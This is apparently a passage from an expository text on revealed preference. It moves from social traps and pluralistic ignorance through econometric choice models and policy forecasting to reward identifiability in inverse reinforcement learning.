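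The tables also count against some theories of why people give. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* says that theories based on altruism or on the pleasure of giving predict that someone will give the same amount in this game no matter what the others give. The 22 instead varied their gifts with what others gave. They may have had a fixed taste for fairness, which calls for a larger gift when others give more. But Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2009), in *Revealed Altruism*, propose that generosity changes the preference itself, so that someone treated generously becomes willing to pay more to benefit the giver. In that case each entry in the table could reflect a slightly different preference.

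These explanations make different predictions when the other person had no choice. Someone with a fixed taste for fair shares should match a gift even if a computer selected it, while someone who responds to kindness should respond less to such a gift. Cox and colleagues include this weaker response in their theory. They also assume that people respond more strongly to someone who goes out of their way to be generous than to someone who leaves a generous arrangement in place. They tested the theory on several two-person games and found the results consistent with it, within the limits of the data.

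### Hiding what one thinks

The Zurich students knew that their classmates' gifts would determine which entry applied. Outside a laboratory, people often have to guess what others would do or think, and they can all guess wrong.

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when someone misrepresents her wants in public because of how others would react. Unlike ordinary lying about tastes, it affects everybody else, because they take her public position as evidence of what people think and adjust their own. In a village of ten people who all privately oppose the mayor, for example, one might be willing to say so whatever happens. Two might speak up only once two others have, and the remaining seven might need three, four, and so on up to nine others, respectively. One villager would then complain and nine would stay silent, just as they would if the nine supported the mayor.

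Now suppose one of the two villagers who were waiting for two others to speak up has a row with the mayor, and will speak up after only one. She joins the first critic. That makes two, which is enough for the next villager to join, and so on until all ten openly oppose the mayor. A slight change in one person was enough to cause this. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the collapse of communist governments in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone.

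A related idea is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others disagree. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for it in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In a 2018 national survey of young married men, only 4 percent had a wife working outside the home. An observer might reasonably infer that few of the men wanted their wives to work outside the home.

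The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers also paid the men for correctly guessing how many in their session had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low. They then told a random half of the men the true number. Finally, each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile service that matched women with jobs.

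Among men who hadn't heard the number, 23 percent chose the service. Hearing it raised the share to 32 percent. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support, as one would expect if the obstacle was a mistaken belief about other people. Three to five months later, 6 percent of wives in the uninformed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 16 percent in the informed group. The share who had interviewed for one was 1 percent in the uninformed group and 6 percent in the informed group. The study was too small to show whether more wives had jobs.

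The men were probably sincere when they told the researchers they supported women's work. In a larger national survey, the researchers gave some men a list of policies and asked how many they supported, without asking which. Comparing answers for lists with and without women's work put support at 80 percent, close to the 82 percent who agreed when asked directly. The news probably didn't work mainly by changing the men's own opinions, because the effect was the same size among those who had supported women's work from the start.

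These are good reasons to believe that the men's behaviour understated their support, but they don't show that 87 percent wanted their own wives to work. Even among the men who heard the number, about two thirds took the gift card. A man can agree that women should be allowed to work and still hope that his wife won't, and some of the wives may not have wanted a job. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, which reports a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but the patterns were markedly different for questions about the effects on the family.

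A second experiment looked at the wives' own choices. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work making calls from home, or the same work face to face in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Of those who got no extra information, 18 percent chose the malls. Telling women that 82 percent of young married men supported women's work raised this share by 15 percentage points, and the company's records show that more of the informed women turned up. So turning down the better-paid job before hearing the figure did not show that a woman preferred to stay at home.

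Learning each other's opinions would not change the behavior of the hockey players who want an edge. Even if each player knew that all the others would like a helmet rule, he would still gain 1 by taking his helmet off. If telling people about each other's opinions changes what they do, a mistaken belief was at least part of what kept them from acting differently. If their behavior stays the same, they may like things as they are, or they may need a rule.

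### The price of leaving alone

Economists often measure what a free product is worth by asking how much they would have to pay someone to give it up. This is the same method as the bonus for wearing a helmet, and it has the same weakness. In the Marketplace interview *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can't* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, who also worked on the Saudi study, said that people might use social media because they enjoy it, or because that is less painful than being the only one who doesn't.

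Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to tell these apart with over 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money a student would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs, and how much she would need if the other participating students at her university were deactivating theirs too. Finally, they asked whether she would prefer all the participants, including herself, to keep their accounts or to lose them for four weeks, and how much she would pay for the outcome she preferred. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives these averages for TikTok.

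| What the student is valuing | Average value of four weeks |
|---|---|
| Her access, with everyone else still on TikTok | $55 |
| Her access, with other participants off TikTok | $39 |
| Everyone's access, according to users | −$24 |
| Everyone's access, according to users and nonusers | −$43 |

A negative value means that students would pay to get rid of TikTok on campus. Results for Instagram were similar. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* summarises earlier figures from the same project. Students would have to be paid $59 to leave TikTok on their own, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

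These numbers can be read as payoffs, like those in the helmet game. Suppose the averages belonged to one student, whose payoff is 0 when nobody on campus has TikTok. Being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would need $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, so being the only one without it must be worth −$79. She uses it because −$24 is better than −$79, but an economist who had only the $55 would have concluded that TikTok made her better off. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressured to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it not to exist. They find that fear of missing out is a key reason why students use these platforms. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a theoretical version in which people who dislike a platform hold out until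 the social disadvantage of staying away gets too great, as they might go to a party they don't want to attend because everyone else is going.

The −$24 figure is more surprising, but it is also weaker evidence. Students often decide whether to use TikTok themselves, but they have never had to decide whether to abolish it. According to an extract from the study reproduced by Screenagers, the researchers presented the large-scale deactivation as a possibility, covering only participating students. A student who thinks it unlikely to happen risks little by offering a high price to express her disapproval of TikTok. On the other hand, her friends elsewhere would still be posting, so she would miss out on something during the deactivation and be less willing to pay for it than for a world without TikTok.

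We also don't know whose benefit she would be paying for. She may enjoy TikTok herself but think it is bad for her classmates, or she may want help controlling her own use, which is a separate problem from being left out. A month-long break for the whole campus might also appeal to someone who would hate to lose TikTok permanently, so being willing to pay for four weeks doesn't show that she wishes the product didn't exist. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* limits the finding to the college students in the experiment. Students see the same people every day, which may make missing out more painful for them than for a retired couple who use Instagram to look at gardens.

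Still, the experiment shows convincingly that we can't treat the $55 as a measure of enjoyment without knowing how the student would feel if she were the only one to leave. To get a firmer figure for how much students value everyone leaving together, researchers could pay a whole campus to go without TikTok for a month and then ask the students what they would pay to do it again.

### Hidden motives

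Some writers use wasteful behaviour to argue that people don't want what they claim to want. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that much medical care is a way of showing that we care about each other, and that its effect on health matters less to us than we admit. Bryan Caplan argues in *The Case Against Education* (2018) that students go to university mostly to get a certificate that impresses employers, and only partly to learn.

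Simler and Hanson cite a RAND Corporation experiment, begun in the 1970s, that gave some American families free medical care and made others pay part of their bills. The families with free care used considerably more of it, but by most measures they were no healthier on average. They also cite a survey in which only about 8 percent of heart-surgery patients would have paid $50 to learn the death rates at local hospitals. Caplan points out that the final year of a degree raises pay far more than the earlier years, although students presumably don't do most of their learning in that year. He also notes that students are pleased when a lecturer cancels a class, and that hardly anyone sits in on lectures at a top university without enrolling, although almost anyone could do so for free.

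The RAND result shows that extra care did little good, but we can't infer the families' motives from it without knowing what they would have done in other situations. For example, a family might ask for an expensive scan that won't help their dying grandfather.

| Why they ask | They learn the scan is useless | Nobody would know if they declined | They can get an effective treatment that nobody would notice |
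|---|---|---|---|
| They think it will help him | decline | ask | accept |
| They want him well, but fear looking heartless | ask | decline | accept |
| They only want to look caring | ask | decline | decline |

All three families ask for the scan today. Telling them that it is useless identifies the family that made an honest mistake. Letting them choose in private doesn't separate the other two, because both are responding to what people would think. The family that wants him well may be stuck in an equilibrium where every decent family asks for a scan, and might be delighted if the hospital stopped offering it. Only the last column distinguishes that family from one that doesn't care.

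Simler and Hanson have some evidence for the last column, because people neglect unglamorous ways of staying healthy, such as sleep and exercise, that probably do more for them than extra medicine. The survey of heart patients may also be evidence for it. But exercise takes effort, and a patient who declines to buy death rates may trust her surgeon or doubt that her insurer would let her change hospitals. Researchers could give patients the death rates for free, offer to arrange a transfer, and see how many still stayed.

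A more general reply is that pursuing a goal inefficiently doesn't show indifference to it. People pursue nearly all their goals inefficiently, including ones nobody doubts they have. A man who drives across town to save £2 on petrol, and burns £3 worth getting there, still wants to save money. To infer that someone doesn't care about a goal because she ignores a better way of reaching it, an observer has to assume that she knows about the better way, believes it works, can use it without help, and wouldn't face embarrassment or some other drawback that the observer has overlooked. These assumptions rarely all hold when someone is choosing a hospital, though they may when she is choosing a washing powder.

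The reply is weaker against a more modest version of the argument. Simler and Hanson don't deny that patients want to get better, and the claim that people care about appearances more than they admit is much easier to support than the claim that they don't care about health. Caplan's free lectures also test a different situation, since they offer the learning without the certificate. The empty seats suggest that most people don't find lectures alone worth the time. But they don't show what people would do if employers stopped asking for degrees, because a student who already spends forty hours a week competing for a certificate has little time left to learn for pleasure.

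How strongly long-lasting waste suggests that people don't mind it depends on whether one of them could have gained by changing alone. Intelligence tests have been cheap and available for about a century, but most employers still ask for degrees. An employer that wanted only clever staff could have gained by using the tests while its rivals didn't. It might have feared being sued, since American courts restrict tests that exclude some racial groups more than others, but Caplan thinks this risk is too small to explain the pattern. He infers that employers also use degrees to find people who are conscientious and willing to conform, which is reasonable because a single employer could have switched to tests on its own. A hockey player, by contrast, would put himself at a disadvantage by being the first to wear a helmet, so he might go without one for his whole career even though he dislikes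 the risk.

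## Predicting choices in situations not yet observed

The neighbour used an inference about the commuter to predict whether she would take a second bus if the council added one at 7:50. The consistency axioms can narrow down what a shopper will buy at new prices, but a council usually wants a single figure, often for something nobody has tried. Economists get that figure by assuming that some part of people's behaviour will stay the same.

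### What has to stay fixed

Suppose a bus company has charged various fares between £2 and £3 over the years and knows how many people rode at each. It can predict how many will ride at £2.70 without knowing why people respond to fares, as long as the old pattern continues. But if the council plans to charge for parking, which has always been free, the company has no past pattern of parking charges and bus trips to extend. To predict how many people will ride then, it has to know something that the charge won't alter, such as how much people would pay to save ten minutes.

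Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that how much an observer needs to know depends on which of these questions he is asking. Marschak belonged to the Cowles Commission, a group of economists. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits the group with the idea of policy-invariant parameters, which are numbers that describe how people behave and stay the same when the policy changes.

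Economists can sometimes predict how people will respond to a new policy by using theory to identify others who already face the same options. If the government adds 10 percent to everyone's wages, someone who earns £10 an hour will earn £11, so an economist can look at the hours worked by people who already earn £11. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, apply the same idea to paying families to send their children to school, where school has always been free. Suppose a family has 1,000 pesos a month and a child who could earn 400. With a school subsidy of 100, the family would have 1,400 pesos if the child works and 1,100 if the child goes to school. A family with 1,100 pesos and a child who could earn 300 already has those options without a subsidy. An economist can therefore use the choices of families like the second to predict what the first would do if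 offered the subsidy.

This works without any formula for how much parents value schooling, but it requires that the subsidy matter to them only as money. If parents take it as a sign that the government thinks school is important, the second family's choice does not reliably predict the first's. The two kinds of family must also be otherwise alike, and the economist needs enough families with the right incomes and wages to compare.

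### The Lucas critique

A policy can break the long-standing pattern of behaviour it relied on. Suppose households like to spread extra money evenly over ten years. Extra income has long come as one-off bonuses, and economists have found that a £1,000 bonus raises a household's spending by £100 that year. The government now promises a permanent tax cut of £1,000 a year. Based on the old pattern, economists would expect spending to rise by £100 in the first year, but a household that believes the promise can spend the whole £1,000 every year. It still wants steady spending, but now expects the extra money to keep coming.

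Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) and credited Marschak and others with anticipating it. People's decisions depend on their expectations, which depend partly on government policy, so a relationship estimated under one policy may change under another. Lucas mainly criticized the claim, implied by the leading forecasting models of the time, that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

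Lucas didn't dispute that those models forecast the near future well, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could be used to compare policies. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after recent errors. They also rarely used data from before 1947, although more data should have helped if the relationships were fixed. Both practices would make sense if the relationships were slowly drifting, and Lucas thought some of the drift came from people adapting to new conditions.

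Even if the critique is right, some patterns can survive a policy change. If the bus company raises its fare to £2.70 and passengers expect no further change, their past choices may still be a good guide to what they will do. Lucas himself thought that people usually adapt slowly. The obvious remedy is to estimate what people want separately from what they expect, so that an economist can change the expectations and leave the wants alone. But this is difficult. Heckman wrote in 1999 that the record of such models was "at best, mixed" and that economic data had yielded few stable parameters.

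### The logit model

Many choices are all or nothing, such as whether to take the bus to work. In the 1960s and 1970s, Daniel McFadden developed a practical way to predict such choices. As he explains in the transport magazine Access, people with different tastes switch from one option to another at different points. When the bus gets slower, the passengers who mind most switch first, so the share of people who take it falls gradually.

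The observer gives each option a score V based on what he can measure, such as time and cost. Each person's utility from an option is its score plus an extra term for everything the observer can't see, including that person's tastes and circumstances. People choose whatever has the highest utility. If the extra terms are independent across options and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the probability that someone chooses option i is

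P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)].

The observer estimates how much weight people put on each feature by finding the weights that make the choices he has seen most probable. Suppose he finds that V falls by 0.05 for each minute of travel and by 0.2 for each pound. Four minutes then matter as much as £1, so people value their time at £15 an hour. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so he can learn only how the options compare.

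To add a new option, the observer scores it with the same weights. The table below shows what he would predict if a town with cars and buses opened a railway.

| | Minutes | Cost | Score | Share before the railway | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | £5 | −2.5 | 52% | 32% |
| Bus | 40 | £3 | −2.6 | 48% | 29% |
| Train | 30 | £4 | −2.3 | not offered | 39% |

The observer has never seen anyone in the town choose a train. He predicts their choices by assuming that they weigh a train's time and cost as they do a car's or a bus's, and that nothing else about trains attracts them or puts them off. If they like being able to read on the train without feeling sick, his score for the train is too low.

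### The red bus and the blue bus

In the table, the train takes 39 percent of the drivers and 39 percent of the bus passengers. The formula can lead to absurd predictions because it always predicts that a new option will take the same proportion from every existing option. This happens because the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on their own scores.

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. A second company starts running blue buses along the same route, at the same times and for the same fare, and nobody cares about the colour. Car, red bus and blue bus all have the same score, so the formula gives each a third. But the blue bus gives drivers no new reason to leave their cars, so the car should keep its half and the two buses should get a quarter each.

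The mistake comes from treating the extra terms as independent. Someone who dislikes the red bus for a reason the observer can't see, such as travel sickness, will dislike the blue bus just as much. Todd and Wolpin describe how economists came to judge models of choice partly by how flexibly the models let people switch between similar options.

A common repair, the nested logit, groups the buses together and adds a number k between 0 and 1 for how independent the extra terms are within the group. In this example the car's share is

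1 / (1 + 2ᵏ).

This gives the original answer of a third when k is 1 and 41 percent when k is one half, and it approaches one half as k approaches 0. But every value of k fits the choices people made before the blue bus arrived, when the town had only one kind of bus. For identical buses, the observer can use common sense and choose a k near 0. For a train that resembles a bus in some ways and a car in others, he has to guess unless he has evidence from a town that already has all three.

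### A railway that had not opened

McFadden decided to test his method on BART, San Francisco's electric railway, while it was still under construction. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, forecast how they would get to work once BART opened, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of trips to work. McFadden says that forecast was based loosely on an older method and partly on enthusiasm for the project. Access (2002) prints his own forecast beside the actual result.

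| Trips to work | Predicted | Actual | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

This is an impressive result for a form of transport that nobody in the survey could yet use. But McFadden writes that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much access to BART by car or bus mattered. They also predicted too many bus passengers and too few people driving alone. The red-bus problem would cause errors in the same direction if commuters saw BART as a better kind of bus, though McFadden doesn't offer this as the explanation.

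The 6.3 percent figure is therefore good evidence for the model's forecast of BART's total ridership, but weaker evidence for its explanation of why people chose BART. A planner who used the model to decide whether to build car parks at the stations could have made a serious mistake, even though the model predicted the number of passengers almost exactly.

### A subsidy the model had not seen

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended at least 85 percent of school days. Officials randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as controls. Total cash transfers averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of a typical family's income.

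Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, tried to predict the effect without using data from any family that had been paid. They fitted a model to families in the control villages, and to families in the other villages before the payments began. In the model, parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. With no subsidies in the data, Todd and Wolpin relied on differences in what children could earn, as in the example of the two families above.

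They then added the subsidy to the model and compared its predictions with attendance in the villages that received it.

| Children aged 12 to 15 | Predicted attendance | Actual attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Boys | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Girls behind in school | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| Boys behind in school | 72.9% | 71.6% |

The predictions were much worse for children who were behind in school but had finished sixth grade, overestimating attendance by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys. Some of the other averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Among boys, predicted attendance was 1.8 points too low at ages 12 and 13 and 4.4 points too high at ages 14 and 15.

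Predicting the change in attendance is a harder test of the model than predicting its level, because most of these children would have gone to school anyway. The model does well for girls here too. It predicted an effect of 10.1 percentage points in the villages that would later be paid, and the experiment gave estimates between 7.9 and 10.3, depending on the comparison. For boys, the model predicted an effect of about the same size, but the measured effects were smaller and usually not statistically distinguishable from zero. A government that relied on the model would have paid for boys' schooling expecting a benefit that the experiment didn't clearly show.

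The model also overstated what working children earned, by about 10 percent for boys and 28 percent for girls. This is a problem because the model could predict the effect of a subsidy only because it used wages. Surprisingly, the prediction was better for girls, even though the model overstated their earnings more.

McFadden's team had to commit to a forecast before the first train ran. Todd and Wolpin worked after the experiment had begun, but did not use the relevant data to estimate their model. This is a good safeguard but a slightly weaker one, because economists who know roughly what happened may build a model that fits it. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to compare other policies, including payments without an attendance requirement, and found a schedule of subsidies that they expected to increase schooling more at a similar cost. Those predictions depend much more on the model,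 because the experiment had tested only one schedule.

### Asking what people would do

Looking back on BART, McFadden wrote that economists had since learned to forecast demand for new products much better by asking people what they would choose in well-designed hypothetical situations. Taking these answers at face value can be a mistake. Taylor's subjects showed about the same average attitude to risk whether or not the money was real, but people seem to be less accurate when they say which snacks they would choose.

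Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, offered people 189 snacks at 25 cents and at 75 cents. One group made real choices, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one at random. On average, 28 percent bought a snack at the low price and 20 percent at the high price, a fall of 7.5 percentage points before rounding. Other people only said what they would buy, and their answers implied a fall of 15.9 points. When a script urged people to take the questions seriously, the implied fall was even less accurate, at 18.8 points.

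Although the hypothetical answers were poor predictions by themselves, they were still useful because people generally bought more of the snacks that more people said they would buy, with a correlation of 0.75. Bernheim and colleagues therefore estimated how real purchases varied with the hypothetical answers across snacks, then used that relationship to predict purchases at a price where they had no real choices. In the simplest version, a ten-point difference in hypothetical purchases corresponded to a difference of about five points in real ones, so the hypothetical fall of 15.9 points became a predicted fall of 7.9.

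To make the test realistic, they pretended that each snack had been sold at only one price, usually the higher one if the snack was more popular. Simply comparing sales of cheap and expensive snacks then gave a fall of only 2.5 points, because the expensive ones were more popular to begin with. Versions of their method that combined several kinds of hypothetical answer gave falls of 7.1 to 8.1 points.

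The economists also tried to predict the effect from real purchases at a single price. Their estimates were between 7.7 and 9.3 points when they used only the high price, and between 7.3 and 14.7 when they used only the low price, so some were nearly double the true effect. Part of the reason is that at least half of the people said they would pay 25 cents for almost any of the snacks. Purchases at that price included few examples of an unpopular offer, so the economists had to guess how the relationship continued for less popular offers.

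A second test used a website where people lend small sums to poor borrowers. Sponsors sometimes promise to match each loan, but they tend to pick borrowers who would attract money anyway. In a randomised experiment, matching raised the speed of fundraising by 1.24 on a roughly logarithmic scale. Ordinary comparisons of matched and unmatched borrowers gave estimates of 2.55 to 3.21. The method, which used the opinions of 833 online workers, most of whom had never visited the site, gave estimates of 0.90 to 1.63. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from the experimental result, though that result was itself quite uncertain.

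Bernheim and colleagues say the method works best when a survey can describe the situation fully and people can easily imagine being in it. One of their hard cases is switching from driving to public transport, which may change other parts of a person's life in ways she doesn't foresee. They also advise against using the method when each situation belongs to a different individual. It might therefore help a company predict sales of the average snack, but it wouldn't help the neighbour learn much about the commuter.

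### Choices that unfold over time

Someone who buys a car is also choosing how she will travel next year, and perhaps whether she will have to sell the car later. An observer has to work out how much she values each stage. In 1994 John Rust showed that the observer can't do this from her choices alone, even if he knows how much she discounts the future. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out what else the observer would have to know or assume.

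Suppose £1 next year is worth 90p to her today. The table gives two descriptions of what a car is worth to her, including money, trouble and pleasure. Having no car is worth 0 in both.

| | Buying a car | Each later year of keeping it | Selling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | −£3,000 | £500 | £1,000 |
| Second description | −£3,900 | £600 | £2,000 |

If she buys a car now, keeps it next year and sells it the year after, the first description values this plan at

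−3,000 + 0.9 × 500 + 0.81 × 1,000 = −£1,740.

The second gives −3,900 + 0.9 × 600 + 0.81 × 2,000, which is also −£1,740. The two descriptions also give equal totals for every other plan that starts without a car. If she already has one, the second description adds £1,000 to every plan's total, so it ranks the plans in the same order.

The second description credits her with an extra £1,000 in any year that she starts with a car, and takes away £900 in any year that she ends with one. Since £900 today is worth the same to her as £1,000 next year, the additions and subtractions cancel. Any other amount would work as well as £1,000, so infinitely many descriptions fit. (The same freedom arises when researchers try to recover a reward function from behaviour.)

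Economists usually get around this by assuming a value for one option in every situation, for example that selling is worth nothing. If they also know the discount rate, how the future depends on her choices and how the unobserved part of utility varies, they can use Magnac and Thesmar's result to work out the values of the other options. Her choices can't confirm the assumption, even though it looks harmless.

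Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues asked in 2021 which predictions about new situations can still be made despite this ambiguity. A prediction is identified if it follows from every description that fits the observed choices. Under both descriptions here, the best plan is to buy a car and keep it permanently, which is worth £1,500 overall. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

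| Change | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| A £1,200 tax on buying a car | She buys (+£300) | She buys (+£300) |
| Buying becomes 40% worse in every respect | She buys (+£300) | She doesn't buy (−£60) |
| Thieves take a quarter of all cars each year | An owner keeps her car (£1,538 against £1,000) | An owner sells her car (£2,000 against £1,846) |

The observer can safely predict her response to the tax because it subtracts the same known amount under both descriptions. Responses to changes that add or subtract a known amount are generally identified, provided the observer knows what a pound is worth to her. Her response to a ban on selling cars would also be safe to predict, because the two descriptions still agree about every remaining plan.

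The effect of a percentage change on choices is usually not identified when the change applies to a value the observer doesn't know, because the size of the change depends on that value. Forty percent of £3,000 is £1,200, but 40 percent of £3,900 is £1,560. The effect of changing what is likely to happen next is generally not identified either. An owner who may lose her car to thieves can no longer count on selling it later, and the two descriptions differ in how much that matters to her. Both kinds of effect can be identified in special cases, and an economist can check for this before relying on a forecast.

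A council that only wants to know how many people would still buy cars after the tax can use either description and get the right answer. Because both descriptions make the same forecast, its success wouldn't be a reason to prefer one of them. It also wouldn't show how much anyone likes owning a car, or how glad an owner would be to get rid of hers. If the council later considers halving the trouble of buying a car, it will need to know how large that trouble is. It could learn more about this by trying the change in a few randomly chosen districts than by watching another ten years of purchases under the old rules.

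## Recovering a reward function from behaviour

Computer scientists meet the same ambiguity when they want a program to infer what someone is trying to achieve, which they often prefer to writing the goal down themselves. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses the example of driving, where a programmer would have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead takes records of how people drive and searches for a reward function that explains them. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the driver is supposedly trying to get a high total.

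*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's costs from its best policy. The paper cites Lucas's critique as the reason to recover the reward itself and not just copy the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

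### A corridor with two rooms

Every morning, an office worker steps out of the lift and turns left. The room on the left has coffee and a window, and the room on the right is empty.

A state is a situation she can be in, here the corridor, the left room or the right room. An action is something she can do, here turn left or turn right. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. In this example they are all 0 or 1, because turning left always takes her to the left room, turning right always takes her to the right room, and she stays in the room she enters. Her policy lists the action she takes in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less a reward counts for each step she has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

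Suppose she gets a reward of c for each step with coffee and w for each step with a window. The left room is then worth 10(c + w) to her and the right room is worth nothing, so turning left is optimal whenever c + w is at least zero. She may want only the coffee (c = 1, w = 0), want only the window (c = 0, w = 1), like the coffee enough to put up with a draughty window (c = 3, w = −2), or care about neither (c = 0, w = 0).

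Ng and Russell found the general condition. Let R be the list of rewards for all the states, P_π the table of transition probabilities when she follows her policy π, and Pₐ the table when she always takes action a. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, the total discounted reward she collects from each state if she follows her policy. Multiplying it by P_π − Pₐ compares the reward she can expect after her policy's choice with the reward she can expect after action a. The condition therefore holds if she could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to her policy. In the corridor, the condition reduces to 10(c + w) ≥ 0.

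If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero for any policy and any building, so "she wants nothing" always fits her behaviour. Someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer left or right, and she could turn left every day for years.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing among the rewards that fit. They preferred rewards that make the chosen action much better than the next best, which excludes a reward of zero everywhere, and rewards that are small and concentrated in a few states. These tie-breakers are sensible, but a program using them here would infer only that she likes the left room, and nothing about the coffee or the window.

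### Moving the coffee

The obvious remedy is to rearrange the rooms. The table shows what she would do in three layouts.

| What she wants | Coffee and window left, nothing right | Coffee left, window right | Coffee and window left, coffee right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (c = 1, w = 0) | left | left | either |
| A window (c = 0, w = 1) | left | right | left |
| Coffee, but no window (c = 3, w = −2) | left | left | right |
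| Nothing (c = 0, w = 0) | either | either | either |

If she turns left in the second layout, c is at least as large as w, so the window isn't her only reason for being there. If she then turns right in the third, w is zero or negative. No layout can rule out the last row.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method. They call an ambiguity experimental if the behaviour seen so far can't separate two rewards but behaviour in another environment could. The remaining ambiguities are representational, meaning no environment could separate the rewards. For example, doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, never changes what an agent does. Amin and Singh also count ambiguity with the zero reward as representational, since an agent that wants nothing might happen to behave like a coffee drinker in every environment.

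In their maze example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or another square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when this doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls reveals that the agent does value y. In another maze, it goes to y, at most 4 steps away, instead of x, at least 11 away. If the distances are exactly 4 and 11, the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent stays where it ends up, y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of x's. If the agent preferred x when x was 10 steps away and y was still 4, y's reward would be at most 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, of x's.

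An experimenter who could change the environment freely would need few tries. He pairs off the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and he finds the worst state in the same way. Then he offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Suppose the office worker likes coffee best and an empty room least. If she is indifferent between a window and a gamble with a 30 percent chance of coffee and a 70 percent chance of an empty room, then the window's reward is 30 percent of the way from the empty room's to coffee's. He can test all the states at once, so with 1,000 states about 27 environments would be enough to find every reward to within 1 percent of the gap between best and worst.

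Amin and Singh think it is unrealistic to assume an observer has this much control, so they also tested mazes where the observer can only add or remove walls. Each maze had 100 squares, of which one gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. With a single maze, even their best attempt misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. They instead propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, and they prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible plan. A later paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), directly addresses generalising to new tasks.

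This is close to a mathematical version of conditional revealed preference, but it assumes that the agent knows each new environment and acts optimally in it from the start. The office worker who turns left out of habit on the first morning after the coffee moves would mislead the observer.

### Rewards that agree here and disagree elsewhere

Some changes to a reward are harmless even though they alter it differently in different states. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that an observer can attach any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and add

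γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The best policies then stay the same in every environment. Suppose the left room has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has zero. The office worker gets an extra 4.5 for entering the room and loses 0.5 on every later step she spends there. Those losses are worth 4.5 at the moment she enters, so she gains nothing overall.

The economist's second description of the car buyer looks like another case, with a potential of −£1,000 for having a car. But it led to a different choice from the first description once there were thieves, because it subtracted £900 for *keeping* a car, whereas the formula subtracts that amount only for still *having* one at the end of the year. If thieves take a quarter of all cars, the average deduction should be three-quarters of £900, or £675. After this correction, keeping the car is worth £2,538 and selling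 it £2,000, so keeping it is the better choice under both descriptions.

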